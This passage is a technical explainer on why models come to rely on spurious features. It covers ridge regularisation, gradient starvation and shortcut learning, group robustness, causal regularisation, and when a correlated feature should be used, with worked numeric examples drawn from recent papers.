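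If there are fewer examples than features, τ stays positive however small λ is. Suppose 2,000 features form 1,000 independent pairs and there are 1,000 examples. As λ approaches zero, the equation gives τ = √(1 − ρ²), which is where C peaks. Reducing the penalty to almost nothing does not help here, because even a tiny penalty selects the smallest weights that fit the data perfectly.

### Which spurious features gain the most weight

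Bombari and Mondelli also derive three upper bounds on C that show what drives it. The first is the size of the covariance between the core and spurious features, so C is zero if the two are uncorrelated. The second is the squared largest eigenvalue of Σ divided by τ, so C must vanish under a very heavy penalty. The third is

τ × √(Var(g) − σ²) × (λmax(Σyy) − λmin(S)) / (λmin(S) × √λmin(Σxx))

where λmax and λmin are the largest and smallest eigenvalues, and S is the Schur complement, the covariance in the spurious features that the core features do not explain. For a single pair with a correlation of 0.9 and τ at 0.1, the bounds are 0.9, 36 and 0.43, and the true value is 0.20. The third is the useful one for light penalties, where it is almost exact for this pair.

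It also contains the largest eigenvalue of the spurious features' own covariance, λmax(Σyy), which Bombari and Mondelli treat as a measure of how simple the spurious feature is. If 100 background pixels each have variance 1, this eigenvalue is 1 when they vary independently and 100 when they all turn blue together. A model can use the shared blue by putting a weight of 0.01 on each pixel, and the squares of these weights add up to 0.01. Getting the same information from a single pixel would take a weight of 1, which makes the penalty 100 times as large.

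They tested this on small photographs of boats and trucks from the CIFAR-10 dataset. They treated the middle 22 × 22 pixels of each image as the object and the rest as background, and added increasing amounts of random noise to the background. As the noise made the background less uniform, C fell and the in-distribution error rose. This agrees with the theory, but the noise also makes the background less informative about the object, so the experiment does not separate the effect of simplicity from that of correlation strength.

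The penalty also depends on the units of each feature, which a developer can control. If the shape number is ten times as large, it needs only a tenth of the weight to have the same effect, so its penalty is much smaller. With ρ at 0.9 and τ at 0.1, this change reduces the colour weight from 0.225 to 0.003. If the colour number is ten times as large, C rises from 0.20 to 0.28. Rescaling all features to the same variance before applying a ridge penalty is therefore a choice about which of them the model will use.

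### What tuning the penalty selects

Developers usually try several values of λ and keep the one with the lowest error on held-out data from the same source. Bombari and Mondelli prove that, under certain conditions, the model chosen this way relies partly on the spurious features. If examples outnumber features, a small enough penalty always lowers the in-distribution error. If the core features are also uncorrelated with one another and have variance 1, C is never negative and at first rises with λ. If there are also enough examples per feature, the λ with the lowest error lies in the range where C is positive and still rising.

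Their experiments show this pattern. C rose until λ was about 10 in the coloured digits, where colour left 0.25 of its variance unexplained, and until λ was about 1 in artificial Gaussian data. When λ was around 0.1, the test error was still falling while C was rising.

For pairs with a correlation of 0.9 and a noise variance of 0.25, the proof requires more than 1,000 examples per feature. MNIST has about 30 images per input value and CIFAR-10 about 17. But the conclusion can hold with far fewer examples than the proof requires. With 400 such pairs and 2,000 examples, or 2.5 per feature, the best λ is 0.1. The effective penalty is then 0.14, well below the peak at 0.44, and C is 0.23. If the noise variance were above about 0.87, the best penalty would be past the peak, but C would still be positive.

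A positive C does not mean that the model would be better off without the penalty. For the same 400 pairs and 2,000 examples, the expected results are:

| | No penalty | λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| C | 0 | 0.23 |
| Average squared error with the usual correlation | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| Average squared error when shape and colour are independent | 1.13 | 0.57 |

Noise in the labels accounts for 0.25 of every error in the table. The unpenalised model does worst when shape and colour are independent, even though its C averages zero, because each of its 800 weights contains a random error. Errors in the shape and colour weights mostly cancel while the two features are correlated, but they add 0.88 in total once the features are independent. In this example, a λ of 0.1 minimises both kinds of error.

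With unlimited data the comparison reverses. The random errors disappear, while an effective penalty of 0.1 still adds 0.13 to the error when the features are independent, compared with 0.015 when they have their usual correlation. C measures only this systematic reliance. Bombari and Mondelli show that C and out-of-distribution error rise together, but they held λ at 1 and varied the data. Their results therefore don't show that a developer with few examples should remove the penalty.

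### Wide models without an explicit penalty

A random-feature model is a neural network with one hidden layer in which the first set of weights keeps its random starting values. Each hidden unit computes a random weighted sum of the inputs and passes it through a curved function such as tanh. Training adjusts only the weights that combine the hidden units. Bombari and Mondelli prove that, when hidden units far outnumber examples, the model's predictions approach those of linear ridge regression with the penalty

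λ̃ = (2d/n) × (μ̃²/μ₁²) + (2d/(μ₁²p)) × λ

Here 2d is the number of input features and p is the number of hidden units. The ratio μ̃²/μ₁² compares the strength of the curved function's non-linear part with that of its linear part. The first term does not contain λ, so a penalty remains even if the developer sets λ to zero.

This happens because the hidden units determine how similar the model's representations of two examples are. The linear part of the function preserves the similarity between the original inputs. The non-linear part acts like separate noise for each example, which makes each example more similar to itself but not to the others. A ridge penalty changes the calculation in exactly the same way. Having more examples per feature weakens this built-in penalty, but adding hidden units does not.

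In the experiment, which used 800 input features and 2,000 examples, the ratio for tanh was about 0.1 and the built-in penalty was about 0.05. C was clearly positive with λ at zero. With a function whose ratio was about 0.01, the built-in penalty was about 0.005 and C was close to zero.

Unlike linear regression, ordinary two-layer networks trained on the coloured digits and on the boats and trucks still relied on the spurious feature when λ was close to zero. The theorem does not cover these networks, because both of their layers are trained. The order in which a network learns its features may also contribute to this reliance.

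### Large models and small groups

In *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) found that enlarging a model can increase its reliance on a spurious feature even when training gives extra weight to the minority group. They reweighted the examples so that every combination of label and spurious feature counted equally in the training loss, then varied the model's size and recorded the error on the worst-performing group.

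| Data | Best worst-group error of a small model | Worst-group error of large models |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial data | 28.5% | about 55% |
| Celebrity photographs (is the hair blond?) | 25.6% | over 60% |
| Waterbirds and landbirds | 26.6% | 42.4% at best |

The large models had lower average error and made no mistakes on the training data. Without reweighting, models of every size did badly on the worst group.

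Sagawa and colleagues attribute this to the amount of memorisation each solution requires. A large model can fit an example it would otherwise get wrong by putting weight on random details that occur only in that example. Memorising examples this way makes the weights larger, and training favours the solution with the smallest weights among those that fit every training example.

Sagawa and colleagues' artificial data show how regularisation favours the spurious feature. Each of the 3,000 examples had 100 noisy core numbers and 100 much cleaner spurious ones, and the spurious feature disagreed with the label in 10% of the examples. A model that averages the core numbers gets about 16% of the examples wrong, so it would have to memorise about 480. A model that uses the spurious numbers has to memorise only the 300 minority examples. If the minority and majority groups were equal in size, it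 would have to memorise 1,500, far more than a model that uses the core numbers. Sagawa and colleagues also found that large models no longer hurt the worst group when the groups were equal.

Reweighting cannot change this choice in a large enough model. In the linear version, once the model fits every example, training without a penalty leads to the same solution whatever the weights on the groups. Discarding majority examples does change the choice, because a model that uses the core feature then has fewer examples to memorise. On the celebrity photographs, a large model trained on a balanced 3.4% of the data had a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for the best small model trained on all the data. However, *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification* (2024) analyses ridge regression on random projections and finds that a model can amplify the difference in error between two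 groups even when they are the same size.

Sagawa and colleagues also found that a stronger explicit penalty reduced the worst-group error of large models but somewhat increased their average error. In a large model with reweighted groups, the penalty has another effect that the two-weight example doesn't show. It limits memorisation enough that the model no longer fits every minority example, so the extra weight on those examples matters again. In small models, the penalty had little effect on either error.

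### When a hidden cause affects the data

A stronger penalty can also help when ordinary regression would be wrong even with unlimited data. In *Causal Regularization*, Janzing (2019) considers features that affect an outcome while a hidden cause affects both the features and the outcome. He wants the weights that describe how the outcome would change if somebody changed the features. Regression finds those causal weights plus an error from the hidden cause that more data do not reduce.

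He shows that, in an idealised model, this error has the same statistical form as the error from fitting noise in a small sample. The model draws the hidden cause's influence at random, so its direction is unrelated to that of the causal weights. A penalty that reduces one error therefore also reduces the other.

Suppose that many uncorrelated features each have variance 1, and that the causal weights and the error the hidden cause adds to the regression weights are orthogonal vectors of length 1. Without a penalty, the squared error of the regression weights is 1. A ridge penalty of 1 halves all the regression weights, which leaves half of the hidden cause's error and removes half of the causal weights, so the total squared error is ¼ + ¼ = ½.

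Cross-validation would not find this penalty, because the hidden cause also affects the held-out data. Janzing instead estimates the strength of the confounding from the regression weights, since in his model a hidden cause tends to put unusually large weights on directions where the features vary little. He compared the two methods in simulations with 30 features and 1,000 examples. He counted a result as a success if its relative squared error was at least 0.05 lower than both the error with no penalty and the error with all weights set to zero. His method succeeded in 69% of the ridge simulations and cross-validation in 8%.

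He also tried a dataset that predicts the taste of red wine from 11 ingredients. He left out alcohol, which is correlated with some of the other ingredients, to make it a hidden cause. His ridge method gave a relative error of 0.45, compared with about 0.8 without a penalty. This test assumes that the regression with alcohol included gives the true causal weights.

Vankadara, Rendsburg and colleagues (2022), in *Interpolation and Regularization for Causal Learning*, worked out which assumption decides whether a stronger penalty helps. Let Γ be the error that the hidden cause adds to the regression weights, and let w be the resulting weights with unlimited data. They define the strength of confounding as

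ζ = (Γ·w) / (w·w)

For uncorrelated features with equal variances, the best penalty for causal prediction is larger than the best one for ordinary prediction when ζ is positive, and equal to it when ζ is zero. It is smaller when ζ is negative, because the hidden cause has made the regression weights too small.

Bombari and Mondelli assume that the label depends only on the core features and independent noise. Regression with unlimited data then finds the right weights, Γ is zero, and a penalty can help only by reducing random error. Janzing assumes that a hidden cause has distorted the weights in a random direction, which makes ζ positive. Shrinking the weights then removes some error that more data would not remove.

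Even then, the penalty does not pick out the core feature. Suppose shape and colour are uncorrelated, their true weights are 1 and 0, and a hidden cause adds 0.5 to the colour weight. Then ζ is 0.2, and the best causal penalty with ample data, according to Vankadara and colleagues, is ζ/(1 − ζ), or 0.25. This penalty shrinks the weights from 1 and 0.5 to 0.8 and 0.4. Their total squared error falls from 0.25 to 0.20, but colour still has half as much weight as shape. Janzing himself warns against using strong penalties as a general way to find causes.

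### When the unneeded directions vary least

A penalty can also improve a probe, a small model that predicts some quantity from a network's internal activations. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, tested whether linear probes find the directions that a network actually uses. Along each principal direction of the activations, the probe's weight is

covariance with the target / (variance + λ/n)

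Without a penalty, a direction with very little variance can get a large weight from a tiny accidental covariance.

In one experiment, researchers trained probes to predict people's birth years from 8,000 prompts to the language model Llama-2-7B. To test a probe, they replaced one person's activation along the probe's direction with another person's and checked whether the model's predicted decade of birth moved towards the second person's. The average squared error was 13.7 with the unpenalised probe, the same as with no replacement. A suitable ridge penalty reduced it to 7.1, but larger penalties increased it again. A method trained directly on the effects of such replacements reached 6.4.

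In the digits, the low-variance direction separates shape from colour, so shrinking it moves weight onto the spurious feature. In these probes, most low-variance directions had no effect on the network's output, so shrinking them helped. Prediction error did not always show whether shrinking helped or hurt. In a small transformer that Emneby and colleagues also tested, the unpenalised probe predicted held-out data about ten times as accurately as the penalised one, yet changing the activations along the unpenalised probe's directions had almost no effect on the output. They therefore recommend choosing the penalty by the effect of such changes rather than by prediction error.

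## Which feature a neural network learns first

Even with almost no penalty on its weights, a neural network may rely on a spurious feature because it learns that feature first. Gradient descent, the usual training method, repeatedly adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. The network therefore learns a feature early if using it lowers the loss quickly, and less loss then remains for other features to remove.

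### How one feature's lead slows down another

The thousand coloured digits show both steps. Suppose a linear model computes ax + by from shape x and colour y, and a positive result means "one". The margin m is this result times the true label (1 or −1), so it is positive when the model is right. The usual loss for classification is the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−m)). During training, each image changes the weights in proportion to the steepness of this loss, 1/(1 + e^m), which is 0.5 at a margin of zero and shrinks as the margin grows.

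Both weights start at zero, so every image pulls with a force of 0.5. All 1,000 images pull the shape weight up, for a total force of 500. The 950 ordinary images pull the colour weight up and the 50 odd ones pull it down, for a net force of 450. The shape weight therefore grows slightly faster at first when the two features are equally strong.

If the colour number is ±2 instead of ±1, the pull on its weight doubles. Each unit of that weight also changes the output twice as much, so colour's contribution to the output grows four times as fast as before, at 1,800 compared with 500 for shape. Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, give the general condition for the spurious feature to lead:

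βs(2α − 1) > βc

Here α is the share of examples in the majority group, and βs and βc are the strengths of the spurious and core features. In the linear example, the strengths are the variances, 4 and 1, and 2α − 1 is the correlation, 0.9. When the condition holds, the loss on the minority group at first rises above its starting value. Fazla and Hashemi prove this only for very wide networks whose weights stay close to their starting values, and only for an initial period of training.

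Suppose that training has fitted colour before the shape weight has moved much. Colour adds c to the margin of an ordinary image and subtracts c from that of an odd one. The colour weight stops growing when the two groups pull on it equally, at c = ln 19 ≈ 2.94. Each ordinary image then pulls with a force of 0.05 and each odd one with a force of 0.95, for a total of 47.5 from each group. Both groups still pull the shape weight up, but their combined force is 95 instead of 500.

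The remaining pull on shape is 19% of the original, again the unexplained share 1 − ρ². At a correlation of 0.99 it would be 2%. If colour and shape always agreed, the colour weight would keep growing and the pull on shape would shrink towards zero.

Shah and colleagues (2020) studied the tendency to learn simple features first, which is called simplicity bias. Pezeshki and colleagues (2021) analysed how the gradient for the other features then weakens, which is called gradient starvation. In this linear example, starvation only delays learning of the core feature, because the odd images keep increasing the shape weight.

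Fazla and Hashemi observed the same order in ResNet-50, a standard image network, as it trained on the waterbird photographs. Every few passes through the data, they showed the network the whole image, the bird alone and the background alone from photographs of landbirds on land. The network's output for the background alone levelled off much sooner than its output for the bird alone.

Colour is also the much stronger feature in many versions of the coloured digits. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (Li, Gai and Zhang, 2026) divides the digits into 0–4 and 5–9 and gives each class its usual colour, red or green, in 90% of the images, so class and colour have a correlation of 0.8. The difference between the average red image and the average green one accounts for 25.4% of the variance in the pixels. The difference between the average images of the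 two classes accounts for 16.6%, but most of this is probably due to colour too, because colour alone would produce 0.8² × 25.4% = 16.3%.

Random noise in the images makes a weak feature even harder to learn. In a simplified model, Li, Gai and Zhang compare a feature of strength β with noise of strength σ. If β is no larger than σ, the main directions of variation in the data contain almost no trace of the feature. If β is larger, the squared overlap between the feature and its direction in the noisy data is 1 − σ²/β². The squared overlap is 0.75 for a feature twice as strong as the noise but only 0.17 for one that is 1.1 times as strong. In their experiments, adding noise to the digits increased the network's reliance on colour, although the noise was unrelated to the label.

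### When the core feature is a combination of inputs

So far, shape has been a single number, but in a real image no single pixel determines the label. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) analyses one of the simplest core features that depend on more than one input. Each example is a list of d numbers, each +1 or −1. The label is the exclusive-or of the first two numbers, which is +1 if they differ and −1 if they match. The third number equals the label in all but a fraction λ of the examples, and the others are random.

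Neither the first number nor the second correlates with the label on its own. A linear model can therefore use only the third, which predicts the label correctly for every majority example and incorrectly for every minority one.

LaBonte and Muthukumar train a two-layer ReLU network. Each hidden neuron computes a weighted sum of the inputs, replaces a negative sum with zero, and multiplies the result by an output weight. The network averages these results. Four neurons are enough to compute the exclusive-or, one for each combination of the first two inputs. They train both layers by minibatch gradient descent, which here estimates the gradient at each step from a batch of new examples.

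The third number has an advantage from the first step. Each neuron starts with an output weight of size θ and a random vector of input weights of length θ, so a typical input weight is about θ/√d. The third number predicts the label by itself, so its weight gets a push proportional to θ. The first two numbers help only in combination, so their weights get a push proportional to how much of the right combination the neuron already has, which is about θ/√d. Both kinds of weight can then grow exponentially, but the third number starts with an advantage of roughly √d, ignoring logarithmic factors, which is a factor of 10 with 100 inputs and 100 with 10,000.

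LaBonte and Muthukumar divide training into three phases, whose lengths depend on the learning rate η, the size of each step.

| Phase | Number of steps, up to a constant factor | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Ia | √(log d / d) / η | In every neuron, the weight on the third number takes the same sign as the output weight |
| Ib | log log d / η | The weight on the third number grows exponentially until it decides nearly all predictions |
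| II | (log d / log log d + log(1/θ)) / η | That weight grows more slowly, and the exclusive-or stays suppressed |

Gradient starvation begins only in Phase II. Before then, the weights for the exclusive-or are only lagging behind. Once the network has a large margin on the majority examples, these examples contribute little to the gradient for any weight, and the growth rate of the exclusive-or weights falls exponentially with the margin.

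The main theorem is that, at the end of Phase II, accuracy on the majority group tends to 1 and accuracy on the minority group tends to 0 as d increases. By then, the network has seen enough examples that it would have learned the exclusive-or if the third number had been random, according to an earlier proof by Margalit Glasgow (2024).

The theorem requires λ to be much smaller than 1/log d, so the minority group must become rarer as the input dimension d grows. By the end of Phase II, the margin on majority examples is about log log d, and each of them contributes to the gradient with a weight of about 1/log d. If λ is much smaller than that, the minority examples cannot reverse the growth of the weight on the third number. A minority that stays at 5% as d grows would not meet the condition. The theorem also lacks the constants needed to determine whether 5% is rare enough at a particular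 dimension, and it does not cover what happens if training continues.

LaBonte and Muthukumar ran simulations for a constant λ, with 100 inputs and ten neurons. When λ was large enough, the weights on the third number first grew too large and then shrank. Several neurons began to learn the exclusive-or at around step 500. The neurons that used the third number remained, and the network eventually had separate groups of neurons for the two features. In similar runs with 50 neurons, the network classified both groups of examples correctly.

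They also calculate how long the exclusive-or takes to overtake in an idealised network with one neuron. Once the spurious weight has settled, the weight for the exclusive-or grows at the rate

R = 2λ(1 − λ) × ln((1 − λ)/λ)

The factor 2λ(1 − λ) is half the unexplained share, 1 − ρ². The table applies their formula to a weight that starts at 0.01. Time is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate.

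| Minority fraction λ | Unexplained share 1 − ρ² | Time until the exclusive-or overtakes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.36 | 13 |
| 0.05 | 0.19 | 18 |
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 59 |
| 0.001 | 0.004 | 404 |

At a learning rate of 0.05, these times range from about 250 steps to about 8,100. They are only a rough guide, because in LaBonte and Muthukumar's plot of one simulation of the full network with λ = 0.1, the exclusive-or stayed suppressed throughout the run. The formula also fails for weak correlations. It gives a growth rate of zero at λ = ½, where the third number is random and a network can easily learn the exclusive-or. But the longer delay at small λ agrees with Xu and colleagues' experiment, in which recovery was slow when the correlation was nearly perfect.

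The analysis covers only two-layer networks, inputs of ±1, and one feature of each kind. However, Li, Gai and Zhang also found separate neurons for the two features in a network trained on coloured digits. They froze the network and retrained its last layer once to predict the digit class and once to predict the colour, with a penalty that favours using few neurons. Of the 32 neurons in the last hidden layer, three encoded the digit class and one encoded the colour. This separation matters for methods that retrain only the last layer, because they rely on the earlier layers having already learned the core feature.

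The phases also matter for Just Train Twice, a method that trains a model briefly and then gives extra weight to the examples it gets wrong. LaBonte and Muthukumar point out that the brief training run must last at least until the end of Phase I. Before then, the model's mistakes may not show which examples belong to the minority group.

### Whether noise from small batches helps the core feature

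Full-batch training computes each step from all the training data, while minibatch training uses a small random sample, which adds noise. Li, Gai and Zhang claim that full-batch training favours the shortcut and that minibatch noise favours the core feature.

In one game-theoretic model of training, the network already contains one part that recognises the core feature and another that recognises the shortcut. Each training example is a player whose strategy is to use its gradient to train mainly the core part or mainly the shortcut part. Its payoff is the fall in its own loss. After each round, the strategy with the higher payoff gains players, and a few players switch at random.

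At the start of the game, the payoffs are:

| Strategy of the example | The update trains the core part | The update trains the shortcut part |
|---|---|---|
| Core | 1 | −γ |
| Shortcut | γ | 1 |

The number γ, between 0 and 1, measures how much the two strategies interfere. Suppose γ is 0.2 and half the examples follow each strategy. With full-batch training, the core strategy then earns an average of 0.4 and the shortcut strategy 0.6. The core strategy earns more only when over 60% of the examples follow it. If all the examples follow the shortcut, random switches would therefore have to convert more than 60% of them to dislodge it, but only about 40% to dislodge the core strategy if all follow that instead. When switches are very rare, the population almost always follows the shortcut in the long run.

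With minibatches, an example's payoff depends on the other examples in its batch. By chance, a few examples that follow the core strategy can land in the same batch and reinforce one another, even if the rest of the dataset follows the shortcut. If the shortcut part of the network is already well trained, training it further reduces the loss less, so the core strategy has a higher payoff in such a batch. Li, Gai and Zhang prove that, with enough examples, all of them eventually follow the core strategy.

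The proof of the full-batch result requires that the shortcut part not be too far ahead of the core part. With γ at 0.2 and an untrained core part, the proof works only until the shortcut part is about 29% of the way to fitting the labels. Beyond that point, the same payoffs favour the core strategy under full-batch training too.

The experimental evidence is also limited. On coloured digits, the network reached 97.10% test accuracy with full-batch training and 98.06% with batches of 128. The test images were in-distribution, so this difference does not show which network relied less on colour. A more relevant measure, based on pairs of images that match in one feature but not the other, showed less reliance on the shortcut with smaller batches. Similarly relevant are the examples' gradients after training, which grouped mainly by colour in the full-batch network and by digit class in the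 minibatch one.

These claims seem to contradict LaBonte and Muthukumar, whose network learns the shortcut under minibatch training, but the two theorems rest on different assumptions.

| | LaBonte and Muthukumar | Li, Gai and Zhang |
|---|---|---|
| Core feature at the start | The network has to build it | A part of the network already recognises it |
| Noise in each step | Negligible, because the batches are very large | Essential to the result |
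| Training data | New examples at every step | One dataset, divided into new batches on each pass |
| Training time | A specified number of steps | Unlimited |
| What the theorem describes | Accuracy on each group | The share of examples whose gradients train the core part |

LaBonte and Muthukumar's proof requires far more than d examples in each batch so that every training step stays close to the average over all possible data. In this respect their training resembles full-batch training, for which both papers predict a shortcut, so the results do not conflict. Neither result establishes whether small batches would help a network that still has to build its core feature.

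LaBonte and Muthukumar derive their result from the actual training rule, so it is more secure than that of Li, Gai and Zhang, who assume how examples move from one strategy to another. A developer could reasonably try smaller batches, but would need images with random colours to see whether they helped.

### Features that are unrelated to the label

Networks can also learn features that have no correlation with the label. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) prove this for a two-layer ReLU network in *Feature Contamination*. In their data, the signs of the core features predict the label perfectly. The background features are independent of the label and lie between 0 and 1 in training, but between −1 and 0 in the out-of-distribution test. The trained network has almost no loss on data from the training distribution but a substantial loss on the shifted data.

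This happens because many neurons each come to respond mainly to one class. Suppose a neuron is active for ones and inactive for zeros, and all the images have some blue in the background. Training on each image of a one increases the neuron's weight on blue along with its weights on the shape. The zeros would decrease the weight on blue by the same amount, but an inactive neuron passes on no gradient, so the weight grows even though blue is equally common in both classes. In a linear network, both classes affect every neuron and their effects on the background weights cancel. Zhang and colleagues prove that these weights therefore stay close to zero.

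The unneeded weight causes no trouble until the background changes. If the shape adds 0.5 to the neuron's sum and the background adds 0.6, the sum is 1.1 and the neuron is active. If the background's contribution changes to −0.6, the sum is −0.1 and the neuron outputs zero, so the network also loses the evidence from the shape.

Choosing the colour of each training digit by a coin toss would thus remove the correlation, but the network might still fail on a colour it has never seen. The unexplained share 1 − ρ² cannot be used to detect this problem, because it is already at its maximum of 1.

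Zhang and colleagues looked for the same effect in large networks. They trained new networks to reproduce the internal representations of networks such as CLIP, which had learned from a large and varied collection of images and text. The new networks performed about as well as the originals on in-distribution data. On shifted versions of the ImageNet photographs, however, they closed only about half of the gap in robustness between standard models and the originals. Zhang and colleagues argue that spurious correlations cannot explain the difference, because the originals and the new networks should inherit the same ones. This does not prove that contamination is responsible, because the new networks copied the originals only on the training images, and many different functions agree on those images.

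In a more direct test, a network was trained on small photographs surrounded by red pixels that were unrelated to the labels. Its learned features showed clear traces of colour compared with those of a network trained on the original photographs.

### Changing the default without group labels

Many methods for protecting the minority group require labels showing which examples belong to it. A developer without these labels can still change the training procedure. The learning rate is easy to change, but LaBonte and Muthukumar's analysis gives no reason to expect small changes to help. The number of steps in each phase is inversely proportional to the learning rate, so halving the rate doubles the length of training without changing the order of the phases. Their theorem covers only small learning rates.

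Fazla and Hashemi use the order of learning to choose training data. They first train a model that gives more weight to the examples with the lowest loss, which makes it specialise in the spurious feature. They then freeze it and train a second model on what the first leaves unexplained. The losses from the two runs give each example separate scores for how hard its spurious and core features are to learn, and the method uses both scores to select a small training set. On the waterbird photographs, standard training on a selected 10% of the data raised worst-group accuracy by 11.33 percentage points. The method requires the spurious feature to be easier to learn than the core feature, because otherwise the first model would specialise in the core feature.

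A larger change alters what the model has to predict. An ordinary classifier learns the probability of each label given an image, so it can stop improving once colour predicts most labels. A generative classifier learns the probability of the image given each label, then chooses the label that makes the image most likely, after allowing for how common each label is. To predict a whole image of a blue zero, it has to model the strokes as well as the colour, so training still pushes it to learn the shape after it has fitted the colour.

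Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, tested this on five standard datasets. For images they used diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from a picture. The classifier adds noise to an image, tries to remove it under each possible label, and chooses the label with the smallest error. For text they trained a language model on passages that each began with a marker for the label, and chose the label under which a passage was most probable.

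Every model was trained from scratch and tuned only on in-distribution accuracy. The harder test in the table measures accuracy on the worst group, except for Camelyon, where it measures accuracy on images from a new hospital. The satellite test also uses images from a different period than the training images. The best alternative is the strongest of the ordinary classifiers, including three methods designed for spurious correlations.

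| Dataset | In-distribution, standard training | In-distribution, generative | Harder test, standard training | Harder test, best alternative | Harder test, generative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.8% | 96.8% | 32.2% | 32.9% | 79.4% |
| CelebA (blond hair) | 92.4% | 91.2% | 50.5% | 68.9% | 69.4% |
| Camelyon (tissue slides) | 95.2% | 98.3% | 78.3% | 78.3% | 90.8% |
| FMoW (satellite images) | 51.1% | 62.8% | 27.5% | 31.8% | 35.8% |
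| CivilComments (online comments) | 90.6% | 79.8% | 53.3% | 58.1% | 61.4% |

The generative classifiers did best on every harder test, although on CelebA they beat the best alternative by only half a point. On CivilComments, they did better on the worst group but lost almost 11 points in-distribution. The image classifiers also differed in architecture as well as training objective, because the ordinary ones were ResNets and the generative ones were diffusion models. Using a generative classifier also takes more computation, since it has to evaluate each input once for every label, and several times per label with a diffusion model.

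Generative classifiers also learn the spurious feature, and use it when it is informative. In the thousand digits, blue is 19 times as common among zeros as among ones. Suppose a blue digit is blurred, and its shape favours "one" by 10 to 1. An ideal generative classifier would combine colour and shape and choose "zero" by 19 to 10. If the colour had been assigned at random, regardless of the digit, the right choice would have been "one".

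## Deciding whether a correlated feature should be used at all

A developer usually has to decide whether a model may use an informative feature, such as the colour of a blurred digit, before knowing whether its correlation with the label will last. The decision depends on how much the feature helps while the correlation holds, how much it hurts once the correlation breaks, and how often that will happen.

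### Comparing the gain with the loss

Suppose the label y has mean zero and variance 1. The core feature is y plus independent noise of variance 1, and the spurious feature is y plus independent noise of variance 0.25. The spurious feature is therefore a less noisy measure of y in training.

The best linear predictor weights each measurement by its precision, which is one divided by its noise variance. The core feature has a precision of 1 and the spurious feature 4. Knowing that y has mean zero and variance 1 adds another 1, for a total of 6. The weights are therefore 1/6 and 4/6, and the average squared error is 1/6, or 0.17. A model that uses only the core feature gives it a weight of ½ and has an error of 0.5. The correlation between the two features is 0.63, so the core feature leaves 60% of the spurious feature's variance unexplained (1 − ρ² again), and the entire drop in error from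 0.5 to 0.17 comes from that unexplained part.

Suppose the relation reverses, so that the spurious feature is −y plus the same noise. The prediction then contains y with a weight of 1/6 − 2/3 = −½, so it misses by 1.5y plus noise, and the error is 2.25 + 0.03 + 0.11 = 2.39. If the spurious feature instead becomes independent of y but keeps its variance of 1.25, the error is 0.69 + 0.03 + 0.56 = 1.28.

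Dropping the feature costs 0.33 on each case where the correlation holds and saves 1.89 on each case where it is reversed. The two balance when 15% of the cases are reversed. When the feature becomes independent, dropping it saves 0.78, and the balance is at 30%. In general, a model without the feature does better than one with it when

p > G / (G + L)

where p is the share of cases in which the correlation breaks, G is the extra error from dropping the feature while the correlation holds, and L is the extra error from keeping it when the correlation breaks. A developer can estimate G from held-out data and calculate L for any particular kind of break. But p depends on where people will use the model, so somebody has to judge it from knowledge of that setting.

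These thresholds give every error equal weight. If all the reversed cases were patients at one hospital, a developer might reasonably drop the feature at a share well below 15%.

A developer who can estimate p can also do better than either model by reweighting both features. If 15% of cases will be reversed, the weights with the lowest average error are 0.38 on the core feature and 0.35 on the spurious one. These weights give an average error of 0.38, compared with 0.5 for either keeping the original weights or dropping the spurious feature. The best weight on the spurious feature is zero only when half the cases are reversed or all of them are independent.

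| Model | Error while the correlation holds | Error when the feature is independent | Error when the relation is reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights from training (0.17 and 0.67) | 0.17 | 1.28 | 2.39 |
| Reduced reliance (0.38 and 0.35) | 0.25 | 0.68 | 1.11 |
| Core feature only (0.5 and 0) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The model with only the core feature has the smallest worst-case error. If a model puts any weight on the spurious feature, its errors under the original and reversed relations average more than 0.5, so at least one of them exceeds 0.5. Someone who cannot judge p at all, or cannot tolerate the worst case, therefore has a reason to drop the feature.

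### The worst-case argument for causal features

A similar argument supports predicting only from the causes of the label. Suppose pollen makes people sneeze, and people who sneeze use tissues. Sneezing equals pollen plus other influences, and tissue use equals sneezing plus noise. Pollen, the other influences and the noise each have variance 1. The best predictor of sneezing puts a weight of ½ on pollen and ½ on tissue use, and its squared error is 0.5, compared with 1 for pollen alone.

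Then a shop gives everyone the same large box of tissues, which fixes tissue use at 5 units above its old average. This is an intervention, which means somebody sets a variable regardless of its usual causes. The error of the model that uses tissues rises to 7.5, and a larger box would raise it further. The pollen model's error stays at 1, because free tissues do not change how pollen makes people sneeze.

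Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, give the general form of this result:

θ_causal = the θ that minimises the maximum over Q of E_Q[loss(y, f_θ(x))]

Here f_θ is a predictor with weights θ, and Q ranges over all the data distributions that interventions on the features could produce. The weights that describe how the causes produce the label have the smallest worst-case error. The result depends on several assumptions:

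- The features include all the direct causes of the label.
- The new environment differs from the old one only through interventions on the features. The way the causes produce the label stays the same.
- The interventions can be arbitrarily large. For mild ones, another predictor may do much better.

*Why Domain Generalization Fail?* (Vuong, Vo and colleagues, 2025) adds two conditions for data such as images, where a model has to extract the causal factor from the input. The input must contain enough information to identify the causal factor, and the training environments must together cover every value of it. A model trained without any very high pollen counts may predict badly on a day with one, even though pollen is a cause.

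Some experiments with real interventions support the argument. In *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning* (2015), models predicted the activity of one gene from that of others, and were tested on data from experiments that altered one of those predictors. In 39 problems the altered gene was a cause of the target, and the predictors continued to work well. In the rest, the altered gene was strongly correlated with the target but was not a cause of it. In those problems, a model that used only predictors whose relation to the target had stayed constant made less severe mistakes than a model that pooled all the training data. The simulated lung-cancer trial in *Can predictive models be used for causal inference?* also supports the argument.

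However, a rule that allows only causes can exclude features a model needs, such as the shape of a digit. In the example with the two noisy measurements of y, it would leave the model nothing to predict from.

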